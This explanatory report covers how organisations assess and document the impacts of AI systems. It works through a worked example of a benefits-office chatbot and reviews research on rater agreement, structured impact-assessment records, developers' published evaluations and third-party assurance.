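Suppose a benefits office wants a chatbot to answer questions about help with rent. Its staff write 300 test questions in English and 300 in Polish, all from imaginary claimants who qualify. The worst mistake would be to tell a claimant that they do not qualify, which the office calls a wrong refusal. Before testing, the office decides to accept wrong refusals in at most 2 per cent of answers.

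The table shows parts of the office's first record and of a second one from six months later, when the supplier replaces the underlying language model.

| Field | First record | After the model update |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Chatbot 1.0, model A | Chatbot 1.1, model B |
| Date | 2 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| Claim: wrong refusals are rare | English: 3 of 300 (1%). Polish: 12 of 300 (4%). Questions and answers attached | English: 9 of 300 (3%). After a change to the chatbot: 0 of 300. Questions and answers attached |
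| Claim: users can reach a person | Staff answered 46 of 50 test calls within ten minutes | Result from March still applies |
| People consulted | Two benefits officers, eight claimants, an adviser from a tenants' charity | The same officers and adviser, four of the claimants |
| Dissent | The adviser wants staff to answer every question about who qualifies, because people wrongly told "no" will not apply | One officer now agrees with the adviser |
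| Decision | Head of service approves the chatbot in English only | Head of service approves model B, but staff will answer questions about who qualifies |
| Next review | A new model, a change in benefit rules, or wrong refusals above 2% in a monthly check | The same triggers, or more than 20 minutes' wait for staff |

The office attaches the questions and answers so that later readers can check whether they were realistic. It also dates each result separately. The test calls from March are still good evidence in September because the new model does not affect how quickly staff pick up the phone, but the office will need to repeat the calls once staff have more questions to answer.

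The new model does better on an ordinary performance metric, answering 285 of the 300 English questions correctly, compared with 276 for the old one. The supplier could fairly advertise this as an improvement, but the number of wrong refusals has tripled.

An increase from three to nine could be due to chance, so the office tests both models on another 900 questions. Model A wrongly refuses nine claimants and model B wrongly refuses 25, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The office can make this comparison only because it reassesses before the switch, while model A is still available. It then adopts the adviser's suggestion from March, which it might have forgotten if nobody had recorded the dissent.

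The office keeps both records. Some New York employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. If the office did the same, nobody could see that the new model had made the problem worse.

All of this depends on the office knowing that the model has changed. The Council on Criminal Justice (2026) advises organisations to discuss with vendors how to handle reassessment triggers and data access throughout a system's life, and to write monitoring duties into contracts where appropriate.

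### Do different assessors reach the same result?

Researchers have seldom tested whether impact assessments are repeatable. No published study seems to have given two independent teams the same system and evidence, had each complete a full assessment, and measured how far their conclusions agreed. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) came close to this set-up. In that study, 38 students worked in teams, each using one of three existing assessments on one of two imagined generative AI systems. But the study examined the exercise's effect on the students, and found preliminary evidence that it could influence how they saw the systems' risks and the responsibility of AI experts.

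There is more evidence about single parts of an assessment, such as rating a harm. Researchers often measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two assessors agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Suppose two assessors each rate 80 per cent of harms as minor and 20 per cent as serious. If they chose at random in these proportions, they would agree on 68 per cent of harms (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 75 per cent, kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22, which is poor.

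In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged 895 possible harms from AI applications. Three of them rated each harm's likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, even with a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. The Australian tool and Mantelero's method rely on both ratings. However, the raters worked from a list of harms, and a team with test results from a real system might agree more.

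A small security study, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), supports that idea. Two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score for 18 and were within one point on 29. Weighted kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalised large differences. The assessors disagreed mostly about controls that a project had documented without providing anything to inspect, such as a security scan that might or might not run automatically. The benefits office can reduce such disagreement by attaching its test results instead of writing "we tested the chatbot thoroughly".

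Better evidence does not settle disagreements about values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that three experts who evaluated the safety of AI in mental health agreed poorly on every factor. They agreed least on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where the reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.087. The researchers counted anything below 0.40 as poor. The experts held different views about what AI should do in mental health care, so clearer instructions would probably not have made them agree.

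*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Five raters scored each benefit, risk and mitigation from 15 workshops, and their overall agreement was 0.71 on Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect. But Kendall's W measures only whether raters put items in the same order, so a strict rater and a lenient one could agree perfectly while giving every harm a different score. That would matter if only harms rated "high" needed mitigation. The study describes the raters as experts, meaning that they worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week.

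These studies differ too much in subject and statistics to compare directly, but they give organisations good reason to distrust a single person's rating. Two people could rate each harm separately before discussing it, then record both ratings and the reasons for any difference. Agreement would not prove them right, since two assessors of the US care-management algorithm might easily have agreed that cost was a sensible measure of need.

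### Storing a FRIA as data

In *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Rintamäki and Pandit (2024) propose storing the EU's FRIA as structured data instead of a Word document or PDF. Their ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines each field and how it relates to the others, so that different programs can read the same record.

Their design has fields for the date, version, contributors and a log of changes. Other fields record whether a FRIA is necessary, the information Article 27 of the AI Act requires, the outcome, and which authority the deployer notified. The vocabulary also separates a system's intended purpose from its use in a particular place. For example, two benefits offices could buy the same chatbot for the same purpose, but a mistake could do much more harm if the office offers it to people whose payments have just stopped than if it offers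 it to people browsing its website.

A companion paper, *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024), examines which answers a deployer could reuse from a DPIA. Pandit and Rintamäki identify 25 high-risk conditions in Annex III of the AI Act, of which 22 require a DPIA and the other three may require one. A DPIA already records details such as the purpose of the processing, the types of personal data, the people the data describes, the length of use and the safeguards.

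Some answers in a DPIA can't be copied into a FRIA unchanged, because a DPIA concerns the people whose data an organisation processes, while a FRIA covers anyone the system is likely to affect. The benefits office's DPIA would list the chatbot's users but could easily omit a user's children, who might lose their home because the chatbot told their mother she did not qualify. Rintamäki and Pandit also note this difference and suggest either widening the existing category of "data subject" or creating a broader one.

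The AI Act requires the EU's AI Office to provide an automated tool for the FRIA, but Pandit and Rintamäki point out that the Act does not specify what the tool should do. The tool might only check whether a deployer needs a FRIA, or it might help carry out the assessment or send the results to the authority.

Software can do the clerical work well. It could reject a record with no date, or find every assessment that relies on a model the supplier is about to retire. When the benefits office moved from model A to model B, the software could mark the old test results as out of date and keep the description of the office's phone line unchanged. But it could also copy a mistake from the DPIA into the FRIA, where a second official might take the repetition as confirmation.

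More capable AI could also suggest harms that the staff had missed or find contradictions in their evidence. But someone with the authority to decide whether one wrong refusal in 100 is acceptable has to take responsibility for that choice. No tool can settle it, because it depends on how the office should weigh a claimant's loss against the convenience of a quick answer.

### Most measures concern the model or its output

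An office also needs evidence to put in its record. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed how computing researchers measure whether AI systems follow ethical principles, and found 791 measures in 257 papers. About 90 per cent of the measures concerned only four principles: fairness (46.4 per cent), transparency (21.1 per cent), privacy (14.2 per cent) and trust (10.6 per cent). The rest covered seven others, including dignity, autonomy and sustainability.

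They also recorded which part of a system each measure examined. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some measures examined several parts.

| Part of the system | Share of measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| How users interact with the output | 25.4% |
| Data or other input | 16.2% |

A test of the chatbot's answers measures output. It can show that the chatbot wrongly refuses one claimant in 100, but not whether that person gives up or phones the office to check. The office would have to follow up with users to find that out, or compare application numbers before and after the launch. Rismani and colleagues found that many measures had little connection to where people experience harm, and that researchers seldom explained what score should prompt a change to the system.

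The review covered computing literature, mostly from 2017 to 2023, so it probably undercounts interviews and other methods from the social sciences. It still shows what a technical team is likely to find when looking for a ready-made test. A team that chooses its tests first may record many fairness scores but no information about claimants who gave up.

### What developers publish about general-purpose models

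The benefits office did not build the language model behind its chatbot, so it depends on the developer for some of the evidence. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (November 2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined what developers publish about models built without a specific application in mind. They analysed 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outside researchers. They also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers.

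The researchers scored each report on seven topics. A report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 if it mentioned one vaguely, 2 if it gave concrete results but little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the results. The averages below combine their quarterly figures for all 186 release reports.

| Topic | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 |
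| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 |
| Privacy | 0.28 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.12 |

The overall average from these figures is 0.56. Reuel and colleagues give 0.77 for developers' reports, perhaps because they also count reports published after release, and 2.64 for outside evaluations. The gap between developers and outsiders is real but probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers searched for outside studies of each topic. An outside study of bias almost certainly did not get a zero for ignoring energy use, whereas a developer's report that ignored it did. The scores also measure how much detail a report contains, not how good the evaluation was.

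Reporting on environmental impact fell from an average of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias also declined over the years but recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025.

Developers' accounts suggest the gaps have several causes. One interviewee said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment a "touchy subject" and said companies report nothing to avoid looking bad. According to a third remark, bias had become something to "downplay" in the current political climate, while companies took sensitive content seriously because it could damage their reputation. But some developers lacked the staff or a reliable method for evaluations, especially of privacy and working conditions.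 Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, though the low scores for privacy and labour are consistent with these accounts.

Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps by testing a model for bias, but they can't find out how much moderators earned or how much electricity training used unless somebody discloses it. Similarly, the benefits office can test the chatbot's answers, but it may be unable to find out whether the training data included claimants' personal details from a leaked file. Its record should state that the developer did not answer this question, because a blank could later look like a finding of no risk.

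Even with fuller reports from developers, the office's assessment would be incomplete. Reuel and colleagues chose to study evaluations that developers make without knowing how customers will use the model. The office would learn little from a good score on a general bias test about whether its chatbot gives Polish speakers worse advice about rent.

### A prototype for outside assurance

A deployer's own staff may be too generous when they judge such gaps. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for outsiders to examine both a system's results and how an organisation built and runs it. They borrowed the term "assurance" from accounting and use it for repeated reviews meant to improve a system, whereas audits mostly come after launch and look for failures.

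The assurer first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. A table shows which of them are responsible for each stage, from deciding whether AI is worthwhile to monitoring it. The assurer interviews them with a prepared set of questions and collects the data, code, models and documents. A scoring guide then rates both the process and the outcome of each part of the work as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

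1. The assurer did not have enough access to evaluate it.
2. It falls short of baseline industry expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It follows best practice.

The first grade is a good idea because it makes a vendor's secrecy part of the result. An assurer who examined Barcelona's recruitment software without seeing its matching rules might have had to give that grade. The other grades depend heavily on industry practice, which is a weak standard if the whole industry neglects something, as developers neglect moderators' working conditions.

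Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large company, where they interviewed four employees. The company had already stopped using the tool, so the review came too late to improve it. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed seven people there, including three who would use the tool's output, but nobody who needed housing. This was a serious omission because the procedure is designed to include affected communities.

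The researchers also gave six experienced practitioners a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions. Five of the six worked, or had worked, for large financial or car companies, and the team found the practitioners through professional contacts and their referrals. Kim and colleagues report early evidence that the procedure is usable, works in different organisations and can identify problems specific to a system. They acknowledge that a proper test would follow organisations over several years, with some assigned at random to use the procedure.

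The pilots do not show whether another team would have given the same grades. The people who designed the procedure also applied it, and they revised the interview questions after the first case. A next step, cheaper than a years-long study, would be to give two outside teams the same interviews and documents from the housing agency, have them grade the system separately, and compare their reasons.
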